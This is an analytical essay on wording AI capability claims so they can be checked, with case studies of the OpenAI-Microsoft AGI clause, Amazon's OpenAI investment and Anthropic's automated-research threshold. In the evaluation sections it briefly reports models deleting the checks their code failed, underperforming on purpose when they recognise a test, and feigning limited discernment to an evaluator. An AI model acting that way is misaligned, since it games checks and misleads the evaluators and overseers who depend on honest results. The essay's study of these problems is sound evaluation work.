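# Making AI developers' capability claims precise enough to be held to account

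## What makes a capability claim checkable

A capability claim is a statement that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do something, cannot do it, or will be able to do it by some date. AI developers make such claims in product launches, safety reports and presentations to investors, and some now have consequences. OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft tied contractual rights to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Anthropic has tied precautions to its models' ability to automate AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance "on all or almost all cognitive tasks". This definition conveys the idea, but two honest people could apply it to the same system and never agree on whether it is AGI.

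Whether anyone can hold a developer to a claim depends a good deal on how the claim is worded. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), an early and broad treatment of the problem, defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely. It warns that when nobody can verify developers' claims, the people who use AI systems or are affected by them bear the risk that those claims are ambiguous, misleading or false.

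### From a slogan to a test

Suppose a developer announces that its model "performs at the level of a junior engineer." Neither the developer nor a disappointed customer could show whether this is true.

A capability claim needs to name the system, its version and its provider, because "our model" can refer to several different things. A model first learns patterns from large amounts of data, a stage called pretraining. Developers then refine it, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Each stage yields a different system, and the product that customers use may differ again. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from a group of government bodies (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), warns that two companies hosting the same underlying model may deliver materially different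 capabilities, for example because one of them limits how much text the model can take in at once.

"Junior engineer" is too broad a description to test, because junior engineers repair faults, write documentation, ask colleagues for help and learn the business. A benchmark, meaning a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks, covers at most some of this work. Yet *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were synonymous with general capability. The developer therefore has to choose a specific task. Suppose it chooses repairing reported software faults, and tests the model on 200 faults from private code, all more recent than the model's training data. Using recent faults guards against data contamination, which inflates scores when a model has trained on the test questions.

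A checkable claim also includes the test setup, which is the prompts, tools, software and computing budget that the model gets. If the tester counts the best of five tries, a model that repairs a given fault once in five gets the same score as one that repairs it every time. What the model can access matters too, since models under test have looked up answers online and have deleted the checks that their code was failing. Our developer settles on one attempt per fault, no internet, and $20 of computing.

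For the measure, a repair counts if the program passes tests that the model never saw and an engineer from the project accepts the change without knowing who wrote it. Setting the pass mark requires testing actual junior engineers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, notes that developers' reports may place a model "above human average" without defining the expertise of the humans. Suppose thirty engineers with under two years' experience try the same faults and repair 60% of them, and the parties adopt 60% as the pass mark. A model that repairs 120 of the 200 has not clearly met it, because a measured rate of 60% on 200 tasks has a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.068). If the lower end of the model's margin has to reach 60%, the model must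 repair at least 134. Unless the claim specifies whether the lower end has to reach 60%, both sides can say they were right about any result from 120 to 133.

The last three parts of a checkable claim are a date, a verifier and a consequence. The date matters because providers change their models' configuration, sometimes in ways that aggregate scores do not reveal. The verifier is a person or body other than the claimant who decides whether the claim is true. A developer that picks the faults, runs the test and announces the score is judging its own claim. One remedy is to keep the questions secret. *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, from PYMNTS, describes a scheme in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests models on data they could not have seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text. Finally, the claim should state its consequence,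 because a margin of error that would be tolerable in a press release may not be when a payment depends on it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, recommends that researchers state the intended interpretation and the decision at stake before they treat a difference in scores as a difference in capability.

The slogan has become this:

> Version 2.1 of Model X, as the developer sells it to business customers on 1 June 2027, can repair at least 134 of 200 software faults the testing laboratory has drawn from private code written after the model's training data ends. The model has one attempt per fault, no internet access and $20 of computing. A repair counts if it passes the laboratory's hidden tests and a project engineer accepts it without knowing its author. The laboratory will report by 30 June. If the claim is true, the customer pays the second half of the fee.

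A capability claim is checkable if two strangers with the laboratory's records would nearly always agree on whether it is true. Such a claim has an operational definition, meaning that it names the test, its conditions and the pass mark. Few of these settings have an agreed default, so the claim has to state them. In early 2026 NIST, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

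The rewritten claim, however, no longer concerns engineers, and a manager who learns that a model repaired 134 faults still does not know whether it could do a new employee's job. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a score supports predictions about other questions from the same set, but real-world work does not come from a standardised set.

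### Reached, not reached, and reached by a date

In the example claim, a developer asserts that a system has reached a certain level. A developer may also assert that a system has not reached that level (a rule-out), or that some system will reach it by a stated date. All three kinds of claim have the same parts, but the evidence for each is very different.

Success on a well-run test is close to conclusive evidence for a claim that a system has reached a given level of capability. A model that did a task can do it, so Barnett and Thiergart describe test results as lower bounds on capability. The main exception is a model that scored well by using a shortcut, but a verifier who reads the records of the run has a fair chance of catching this.

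Failure is much harder to interpret than success. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". A low score may mean that the system lacks the capability, or that the prompt was confusing, the model had the wrong tools, a safeguard made it refuse, or it recognised the test and underperformed on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from cybersecurity in which it would have been wrong to rule out a capability because of a low score. In an early test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Another team put the same model inside better software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

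*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests were in general "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". By October 2026, *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) called it a commonplace that tests put only a lower bound on capability. It adds that a model that draws finer distinctions than its evaluator can work out which cases look alike to the evaluator and answer as if it couldn't tell them apart either, whereas a model that really can't tell them apart has no way to fake being able to.

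Testing can still help rule out a capability, and McCaslin and colleagues describe a method that uses an easy test. In their example, an evaluator wants to know whether a model can give expert help with laboratory problems, and sets a multiple-choice test on which novices (undergraduates in science and engineering) score 60%. Answering multiple-choice questions is probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory, so a model that scores below 60% very likely lacks the more demanding skill. A score above 60% shows little and calls for further testing. The evaluator registers this interpretation with an outside party before the test, so that nobody can change the threshold afterwards. A test meant to rule out a capability should be easy, while one meant to establish it should be hard, so developers who use one test for both purposes will usually get a weak answer to at least one of the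 two questions.

Even this method assumes that the model was not deliberately underperforming and that nobody will later find a better way to use it. A rule-out can therefore defensibly claim only that evaluators with particular skills, tools and budget could not get the model to do the task by a given date. That can be enough for misuse by people. Barnett and Thiergart accept in principle that evaluators need only outperform the likely attackers. Evaluators could plausibly outperform amateurs, but it is much less plausible that they could outperform states. Barnett and Thiergart do not apply the same standard to AI systems acting on their own, which might use abilities that no evaluator had found.

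Secrecy also makes claims harder to check, because the questions in a test of weapons knowledge may be dangerous to publish. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, distinguish descriptive claims (the model gets a certain score on a benchmark) from normative ones (the model is safe enough, or below a threshold of concern). They find that claims become less reproducible as their consequences grow. Outsiders can usually obtain the code, model and test set behind an ordinary image-recognition result, but they often have no method to trace when a developer concludes that its model poses low systemic risk. The paper proposes showing sensitive material to reviewers in confidence. If even those reviewers cannot see the evidence for a claim, the claim could not be used as proof that a model is below a threshold.

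Nobody can check a forecast before its date, but afterwards almost anyone can, provided that the test still exists and the parties wrote down the pass mark at the start. "We expect human-level systems within a few years" names neither a test nor a pass mark. Testing today's models is of limited help in predicting what later ones will do. Safety policies often rely on precursor capabilities, easier skills that should appear before dangerous ones and so give warning. Barnett and Thiergart object that nothing guarantees this order, and that both kinds of skill may appear together after a single improvement in method.

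### Who gains from the answer

A developer may profit from declaring a capability early. The announcement can attract investment and customers, and under some contracts it can release the developer from obligations. The developer may also profit from declaring late. Many developers have published safety frameworks, which commit them to particular safeguards once their models reach stated capability thresholds, and those safeguards cost money and can delay a release. A developer can face both incentives at the same time, about the same model. Its contract partners can have a stake too, since a partner whose rights end when AGI arrives would prefer that it arrive late.

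McCaslin and colleagues list reporting practices that understate or overstate a model's capabilities. Some evaluators have published results only for models with safeguards switched on, which makes the models look less dangerous than they would be if someone got around the safeguards. In general capability tests, companies have tried out several variants of a model to fit particular benchmarks, or have compared their own new scores with rivals' old ones. A verifier can compare how a developer ran the two kinds of test. If the developer put a lot of effort into prompts and used a lot of computing to obtain its advertised coding score, but ran its hazard tests on default settings, its claim to have ruled out a dangerous capability deserves little weight. A contract or policy could require the hazard tests to use a setup at least as strong as the one behind the advertised score.

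### Rules, standards and Goodhart's law

Legal drafters also choose between vague and precise wording, which they call the choice between standards and rules. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, and a judge decides what it means after the event. "Do not exceed 50 kilometres an hour" is a rule, with its content fixed beforehand. *Rules Versus Standards*, by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992), is the usual source for this distinction and compares the costs of each. Rules typically cost more to create than standards but less to use, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever later judges them. People are also more likely to comply with a rule because it is easier to work out what it requires.

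For AI, this means precision is most worthwhile in tests that will be used repeatedly. A threshold that a company checks for each new model is worth drafting carefully, because it is drafted once but has to be interpreted in every dispute. A definition of AGI that two parties expect to invoke only once, for a system nobody has yet built, is less worth the effort and easier to get wrong. Kaplow also distinguishes this kind of precision from mere detail. "Comparable to a junior engineer, having regard to quality, speed, cost and supervision" is longer than the original slogan but leaves just as much for a judge to decide.

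Rules catch some harmless conduct and miss some harmful conduct. A speed limit may forbid driving at 55 on an empty road but permit 45 in fog. People who know exactly what a rule covers can also arrange their conduct to suit themselves. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation about monetary policy in the 1970s, is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The number of faults a model repairs tracks its engineering skill as long as developers are trying to improve that skill. Once a fee depends on the number, they may find it easier to train the model on faults of just that type, or to submit the luckiest of ten variants. A developer that wants to stay under a threshold can use similar methods to lower its result. Gaming of this kind changes the measured result, or how the definition is read, without changing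 the capability itself. Standards are harder to game than rules because the judge can take such tricks into account, but this flexibility also makes them harder to enforce.

Drafters often respond by combining the two. Vishwarupe and colleagues first defined which papers their proposal for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would cover by using a bright line for training computation (10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, figures taken from existing laws). A developer could stay under it by training a small but dangerous model, so they added papers that present evidence of certain dangerous capabilities, whatever the computation. Researchers might then avoid claiming to have found any, so the final version covers every paper that reports a test for those capabilities, regardless of the result. Reviewers will still have to decide which tests count as tests for "strategic deception", one of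 the listed capabilities.

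## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

In 2019, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that some of the rights Microsoft had bought from OpenAI would end when OpenAI built AGI. They changed the terms in 2023 and 2025 and abandoned the arrangement in April 2026. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the public wording from each stage, and a lawsuit has revealed some of the private wording. Although billions of dollars depended on the clause and both companies could afford excellent lawyers, they never published a version that an outsider could have applied.

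### "Most economically valuable work"

OpenAI's definition of AGI predates its contract with Microsoft. In its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter explained the organisation's purpose, and no money depended on how readers interpreted the definition.

That changed in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion and supplied computing in exchange for access to OpenAI's technology, as The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* describes. OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", so anything that counted as AGI would fall outside the deal. The contract stayed private until 2026, when it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s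 definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

The drafters copied the Charter's definition of AGI almost word for word, but they wrote "system" where the Charter has "systems". Ten specialised systems might together outperform people at most work even if none could alone. They would arguably be AGI under the Charter but not under the contract.

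The definition leaves nearly every other term open. "Highly autonomous" could mean working without supervision for an hour or for a year. "Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost, and "humans" to average workers or the best ones. "Most" needs a unit. Suppose office work takes up 40% of the hours people work but earns 55% of their wages. Software that beat people at all office work and nothing else would outperform them at most work measured by wages, but not by hours. The meaning of "economically valuable" can also change over time, because the price of a task tends to fall once a machine can do it cheaply. Unless the parties fix the list of work as it stood in a particular year, a system that automates a trade may shrink that trade's share of the total value, so that automating it counts for less toward "most".

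Until October 2025, OpenAI's board alone could declare that AGI had arrived, as TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* explains. A declaration would have kept OpenAI's most valuable system from Microsoft, so OpenAI stood to gain from a decision its own board would make. Microsoft could have sued, and a court would have had to decide what "most" meant in the definition of AGI. In 2023 the financial columnist Matt Levine, whom Willison quotes, imagined OpenAI building a benevolent superintelligence, paying its investors what it owed them and saying "bye", and the investors discovering that they had "no legal recourse".

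One could argue for leaving the decision to the board, because in 2019 nobody knew what AGI would look like, and the Charter describes OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty" as one to humanity. A precise test might have obliged the board to hand a dangerous system to a commercial partner because it fell just short of the threshold. But this argument depends on the board's judgement being independent of the company's finances, and declaring that AGI had been reached would have been worth a great deal to OpenAI.

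### A hundred billion dollars in profit

OpenAI capped the profits its early investors could receive, and in 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly used that cap to define AGI. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported, in a passage relayed by Willison, that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once it had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. That total was about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI had given to investors. The companies had not disclosed the agreement, so this wording comes from the reporters.

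The profit test protected Microsoft from losing its rights if OpenAI's board declared an impressive but unprofitable model to be AGI. The board still had the power to declare AGI, however, and published accounts don't make clear how that power related to the profit test.

A profit figure is easier to verify than "most economically valuable work", because accountants can audit profits, but profits depend on prices, costs and the number of customers as well as on what a system can do. Suppose 500 million people each pay $20 a month for a chatbot that offers little beyond companionship. Revenue is $120 billion a year, and if a fifth of that is profit, the developer's total profit passes $100 billion in a little over four years. A system that outperformed every professional would never reach that figure if its owner gave it away. Competition could also keep profits below it. If three developers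 built equally capable systems at the same time and cut their prices almost to cost, they might never reach "AGI" by this measure, although a monopolist with the same system would.

However, the reported words are "ability to generate", and a system may have that ability before it has earned anything. On this reading, the free system might qualify, because its owner could have charged for it, and Microsoft could lose its rights before it had received the money. Somebody would also have to estimate the ability by forecasting sales, prices, costs and rivals' behaviour over some number of years, and the reports mention no forecaster, period or method. Profits already earned can be audited but are a poor measure of capability. Potential profits are a closer measure, but the parties could have argued about them indefinitely.

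The figure may not have been fixed either. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported that evidence in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 showed Microsoft had planned for a return of $92 billion on its early investments of about $13 billion. California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI* adds that, under a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, this target would rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI met it. Even without inflation, four such increases would take it to about $191 billion (92 × 1.2⁴). If the definition of AGI followed what investors were entitled to, as the reported wording suggests, the threshold for AGI would have roughly doubled in four years even if nobody's view of machine intelligence had changed.

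The profit test makes much more sense as a test of whether Microsoft had made enough money from its investment than as a test of whether OpenAI had built AGI. OpenAI could also have gamed it without changing what its systems could do, by raising prices or cutting research to meet it sooner, or by building more data centres to delay meeting it.

### The expert panel

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to become a more conventional company. The restructuring took nearly a year to negotiate and caused tension with Microsoft, according to Fortune. On 28 October OpenAI (2025) announced that its for-profit arm had become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders, and that Microsoft held about 27% of it. OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but its declaration would now be "verified by an independent expert panel".

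The clause finally had a verifier other than the company claiming AGI. The companies also reduced the consequences of a finding of AGI. Microsoft secured rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI, so such a finding would no longer cut off its access altogether. It would still have ended the exclusivity of those rights and Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. It could also have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. Microsoft gave up some control over OpenAI's choice of cloud provider, and in return OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

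Of these changes, the longer licence probably helped Microsoft more than the panel did, because it left Microsoft with less to lose from a bad verdict.

OpenAI published almost nothing about how the panel would work. TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* noted that it was unclear who would sit on the panel, who would choose them and how they would decide. The October announcement does not mention what evidence the panel would see, whether it could run its own tests, or how long it could take. OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, and would have to keep paying until the panel verified AGI. If OpenAI's revenue were $60 billion a year, each month of deliberation would be worth $1 billion to Microsoft. Without a deadline, Microsoft would have a financial incentive to prolong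 the review by asking for more tests.

The announcement does not define AGI either. The published terms add a judge of whether AGI has been reached, but no criteria for the judge to apply. They therefore do not support TechRadar's claim that the deal turned AGI from a buzzword into "a formal, technical milestone".

The terms also depended on different events. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last "until" AGI, while its research rights and revenue share would last until the panel had verified AGI. Computing thresholds would apply if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared it. Suppose OpenAI declared AGI in January, the panel agreed in September, and its report concluded that the system had qualified since the previous November. The announcement doesn't make clear which of those months would have ended Microsoft's exclusivity. The full contract may have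 dealt with this, but the public had only the summary.

The leaders of both companies had little faith in the term. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and that Microsoft's Satya Nadella had been dismissive of companies awarding themselves an AGI milestone. AGI had a definition but no target date. Around the time of the deal, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set a different goal with a date, a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, but said they would "define what that means" when the time came.

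On 27 February 2026, as OpenAI announced a large investment from Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) to reassure people that their partnership had not changed. Under the heading "AGI definition and processes are unchanged", they confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI still stood. They did not repeat the definition, and outsiders had at least two candidates for it, the Charter's wording and the $100 billion figure, so only the two companies could check whether the statement was true.

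### Dates and a cap

Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep paying Microsoft the same share of its revenue until the end of 2030, up to an overall limit and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison read that last phrase as the end of the AGI clause.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
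| Exclusivity of that licence | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not covered in the announcement |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

Microsoft gave up its exclusivity, so other large cloud providers could sell OpenAI's models. In return, it gained payments that OpenAI could no longer end early by declaring AGI, and it stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share. OpenAI gained a cap on what it owed Microsoft and the right to sell all its products through any cloud provider.

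In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed that some of Microsoft's rights would end when OpenAI's systems could make its early investors a certain amount of money, a threshold they called AGI. In 2026 they agreed on an explicitly financial limit, under which OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would end when they reached a cap, or after 2030 if that came sooner. The companies have not published the cap, but an accountant who knows the amount can tell whether OpenAI has reached it.

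With a calendar date, such as the end of 2032, everyone can agree when it has arrived without a panel, a test or access to the model. Neither company can change the date, and both can plan around it. OpenAI could still exploit a date by delaying the release of an important model until the licence lapses, or by signing long contracts under which customers pay mostly after 2030. But a partner can detect a delayed product or an odd payment schedule far more easily than a stretched reading of "outperform".

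The new terms removed any link between Microsoft's licence and AGI, the parties' original concern. The 2019 licence stopped at AGI because OpenAI did not want a commercial partner to have rights over such an important technology. Under the new terms, Microsoft could use such a system for up to about four years if OpenAI built it in 2028, but not at all if OpenAI built it in 2040, because the licence would have expired long before. Dates therefore work well in place of the AGI clause for dividing money between the two companies, but they do not settle who should control a very powerful system. By 2026, dividing money had largely displaced control as the clause's purpose. That change began with the profit definition and continued in October 2025, when Microsoft secured rights to models built after AGI.

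### "Welcome to the AGI era"

On 3 September 2026, a little over four months after the clause ended, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes Frederic Lardinois of The New Stack, a technology news site, on the press briefing. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, acknowledged that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" but suggested that people might later see Astra as the model that marked its arrival. He thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and his closing words were "Welcome to the AGI era." When a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

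Brockman's literal claim was that a certain feeling would not be unreasonable. He did not say that Astra was AGI, that it outperformed humans at most economically valuable work, or that it had passed any test of either. Astra could have failed at any task the next day without proving him wrong, because an era has no sharp beginning and his remark about future observers was a guess about what they would think. His one definite statement was about the contract, and it is the clearest public confirmation that Willison had read the April terms correctly.

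Siegler, a technology columnist, concluded that Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term, and expected headlines to repeat the closing line and omit the qualifications. His evidence against the claim was that a computer still couldn't arrange a parent's journey home from the airport. This test is no better than Brockman's feeling, since nobody had agreed that AGI meant arranging journeys. The term was so loosely defined that a company president and a sceptical columnist could contradict each other in public without disagreeing about anything Astra could do.

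Under the October 2025 terms, billions of dollars would have depended on the answer to the journalist's question. If OpenAI had formally declared AGI, the panel would have reviewed the claim, and a favourable verdict would have stopped OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. Brockman would have had to either make a claim that experts would examine or avoid the phrase. Whatever its faults as a definition, the clause gave one well-funded company a reason to challenge OpenAI's use of the term. Microsoft's revenue no longer depends on whether OpenAI is right, though investor law still applies to such claims and gives forecasts less protection around an initial public offering (IPO), when a company first sells shares to the public.

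### The Charter's promise and Amazon's condition

OpenAI has made another promise that depends on AGI. In its Charter, it worried that the last stage of development might become a race with no time for precautions, so it committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

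This has a number and a time period, which the definition of AGI lacks, and a forecast is the right kind of trigger for a promise that has to take effect before the event. But OpenAI did not name anyone to make the forecast. Two well-informed people might put a rival's chances at 30% and 70%, and the outcome would not prove either of them wrong, because both estimates leave a substantial chance of success and of failure. "Success" means building AGI, so every gap in that definition also makes the promise less precise.

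OpenAI could have made the trigger measurable. For example, it might have asked outside forecasters each quarter how likely it was that a named rival would pass a specified test within two years, and committed to act once their median answer exceeded 50%. Under the Charter as written, OpenAI both estimates the probability and decides whether the rival is safety-conscious enough to deserve help. Keeping the promise could destroy OpenAI's business, so it has a strong reason to judge other projects far from AGI or careless about safety. Unlike the Microsoft contract, the promise also names no counterparty who might object. If OpenAI believes that it reached AGI first, the condition can never be met, so talk of an AGI era that began with Astra is conveniently consistent with doing nothing. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, although heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission*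 (2026) found that the principles Altman had published that spring were less about a future AGI and more about the present.

On 25 February 2026, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that Amazon was negotiating an investment in OpenAI. Amazon would invest $15 billion at once, and a further $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued an IPO. These terms would have given OpenAI a second financial reason to announce AGI early, in addition to the revenue share it was then paying Microsoft, although OpenAI could also have met the condition by pursuing an IPO.

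Two days later Amazon filed the signed commitment with the US securities regulator. GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* reports that, under the filing, either an IPO or a "Mandatory Funding Event" would oblige Amazon to pay the $35 billion. Amazon had blacked out the definition of the second event. Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026) carries a standard notice that the omitted passages are "not material" and of a type the company treats as private. The filing therefore confirms that there was a secret milestone, but not that it was AGI.

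Altman appeared to deny it. He told the broadcaster CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," and GeekWire took this to mean that Amazon's deal had no AGI clause. But his statement only covers deals that stop at AGI, as parts of Microsoft's would have, whereas the reported condition would have made Amazon start paying. Altman may well have meant to rule out both.

Amazon had completed its $50 billion investment by the end of July 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. But the agreement also let Amazon buy the remaining shares at any time, so the payment does not show that OpenAI had met the milestone or what the milestone was.

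The IPO trigger in the same agreement is far easier to check, because anyone could work out the deadline from the dates of two documents. Once OpenAI had filed confidentially for an offering and notified Amazon, Amazon's deadline would be four weeks after the notice or five business days after OpenAI's public filing, whichever came later. Amazon also told the regulator, in its summary of the agreement, that the obligations would end if it had not invested the money by 31 December 2028, so a dispute over the secret milestone could not have kept the commitment open indefinitely.

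## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Under the AGI clause, OpenAI stood to gain by announcing that it had reached a capability. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has had the opposite incentive since it published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. Under this safety framework, declaring a threshold met can trigger costly safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes the RSP as the first framework of its kind and counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones.

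One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI systems that do AI research and development (R&D). Anthropic worries that such systems could speed up progress so much that the other dangers the policy covers, such as help with making biological weapons, would all develop very quickly. Anthropic has reworded this threshold at least five times, and in November 2026 it announced that it had met the threshold.

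### From a list of tasks to a rate of progress

The threshold began in 2023 as a test of autonomy. According to Anthropic's (2026) public history of the policy, the first version specified placeholder tasks, meant to represent work that takes an expert two to eight hours, and required Anthropic to repeat its tests every three months. These terms were precise enough for Anthropic to recognize when it had broken them. Reviewing its first year, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It had also replaced the placeholder tasks without amending the policy, although one reading of the text required an amendment, and had left basic techniques out of some tests, such as taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that its policy needed more flexibility.

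Version 2.0, from October 2024, defined the threshold by a model's effect on research. A model would cross it if it could either "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" (as quoted by Williams and Freund) or cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling combines growth in training computation with improvements in method. If a developer trains with three times as much computation and its methods get three times as much out of each unit, its effective scaling is ninefold.

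This wording came closer to what Anthropic feared, but it was harder to check, because outsiders could rerun a list of tasks but don't know what Anthropic's entry-level researchers do. "Remote-only" usefully excludes physical work. But "fully" also excludes a model that could do 95% of the job, even though such a model might change the pace of research considerably.

In March 2025, version 2.1 split the two conditions into separate levels, with AI R&D-4 covering the automated junior researcher and AI R&D-5 covering the dramatic acceleration. Anthropic wanted to make clear which thresholds would require safeguards beyond those it already had. The split made the policy easier to apply, since anyone who knew which level a model had reached could look up what the policy required of Anthropic.

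Version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the lower level. The remaining threshold was a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which Anthropic had used to measure AI R&D-5. Readers soon noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate at which models' overall capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, on 2 April, Anthropic chose the rate of improvement in capabilities. It presented this as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy's substance.

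The two readings differ greatly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives the example of a normal year in which computing triples and methods become three times as efficient, for an effective scaling of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an effective scaling of 9 × 9 = 81. If computing still only triples, methods have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of improvement (3³).

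Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster researchers must work for methods to improve three times as fast. Better methods come from people's work and from computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and AI speeds up only the people, they must work 3² = 9 times as fast. Cotra's own range is roughly four to nine times, and perhaps ten once researchers have used up the easier ideas. Version 3.0 could therefore have meant that researchers worked either twice or about nine times as fast.

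Version 3.1 also changed the baseline from the rate of progress between 2018 and 2024 to the rate Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to the research. People can disagree about how to measure progress in the earlier period, but there is a record to examine. The new comparison depends on Anthropic's estimate, because nobody can observe how fast it would have improved its models in 2026 without AI.

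By version 3.4, in force from 8 July 2026, Anthropic had restored an observed rate to the threshold. Progress must now be double both the expected rate and "the fastest rate of extended progress" that Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines "extended" as at least three model generations. The observed rate gives a verifier some history to examine and stops Anthropic from raising a false alarm by comparing a good year with a slow one. It also makes the threshold harder to reach, since progress must be double whichever rate is higher.

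Automated research must also plausibly have contributed a lot to the doubling, in such a way that continuing the trend "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration". Version 3.1 required only that the trend "could" do so. In both versions, the threshold is met "if we determine" that it is, so Anthropic verifies its own claim. Models can also meet the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. This second criterion is more concrete, but the acceleration criterion would probably be met first.

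### Lighter consequences

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. This implied that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 removed that language. Anthropic's main argument is that a developer pausing alone could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry adopt security strong enough to keep states from stealing a model, but it does not promise to do so alone.

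The second reason Williams and Freund report is that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, since doing so would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. Lighter consequences weaken that incentive, but a declaration then achieves less. Under the old policy, once a model crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" setting out the risks from a model pursuing its own goals and how Anthropic had dealt with them. Anthropic now recommends a "strong argument" of this kind to the industry but does not commit to making one itself. Its commitments at the threshold include ambitious security research, complete logs of its critical AI development work, systematic checks on Claude's behaviour, and a risk report reviewed by at least one disinterested outside expert.

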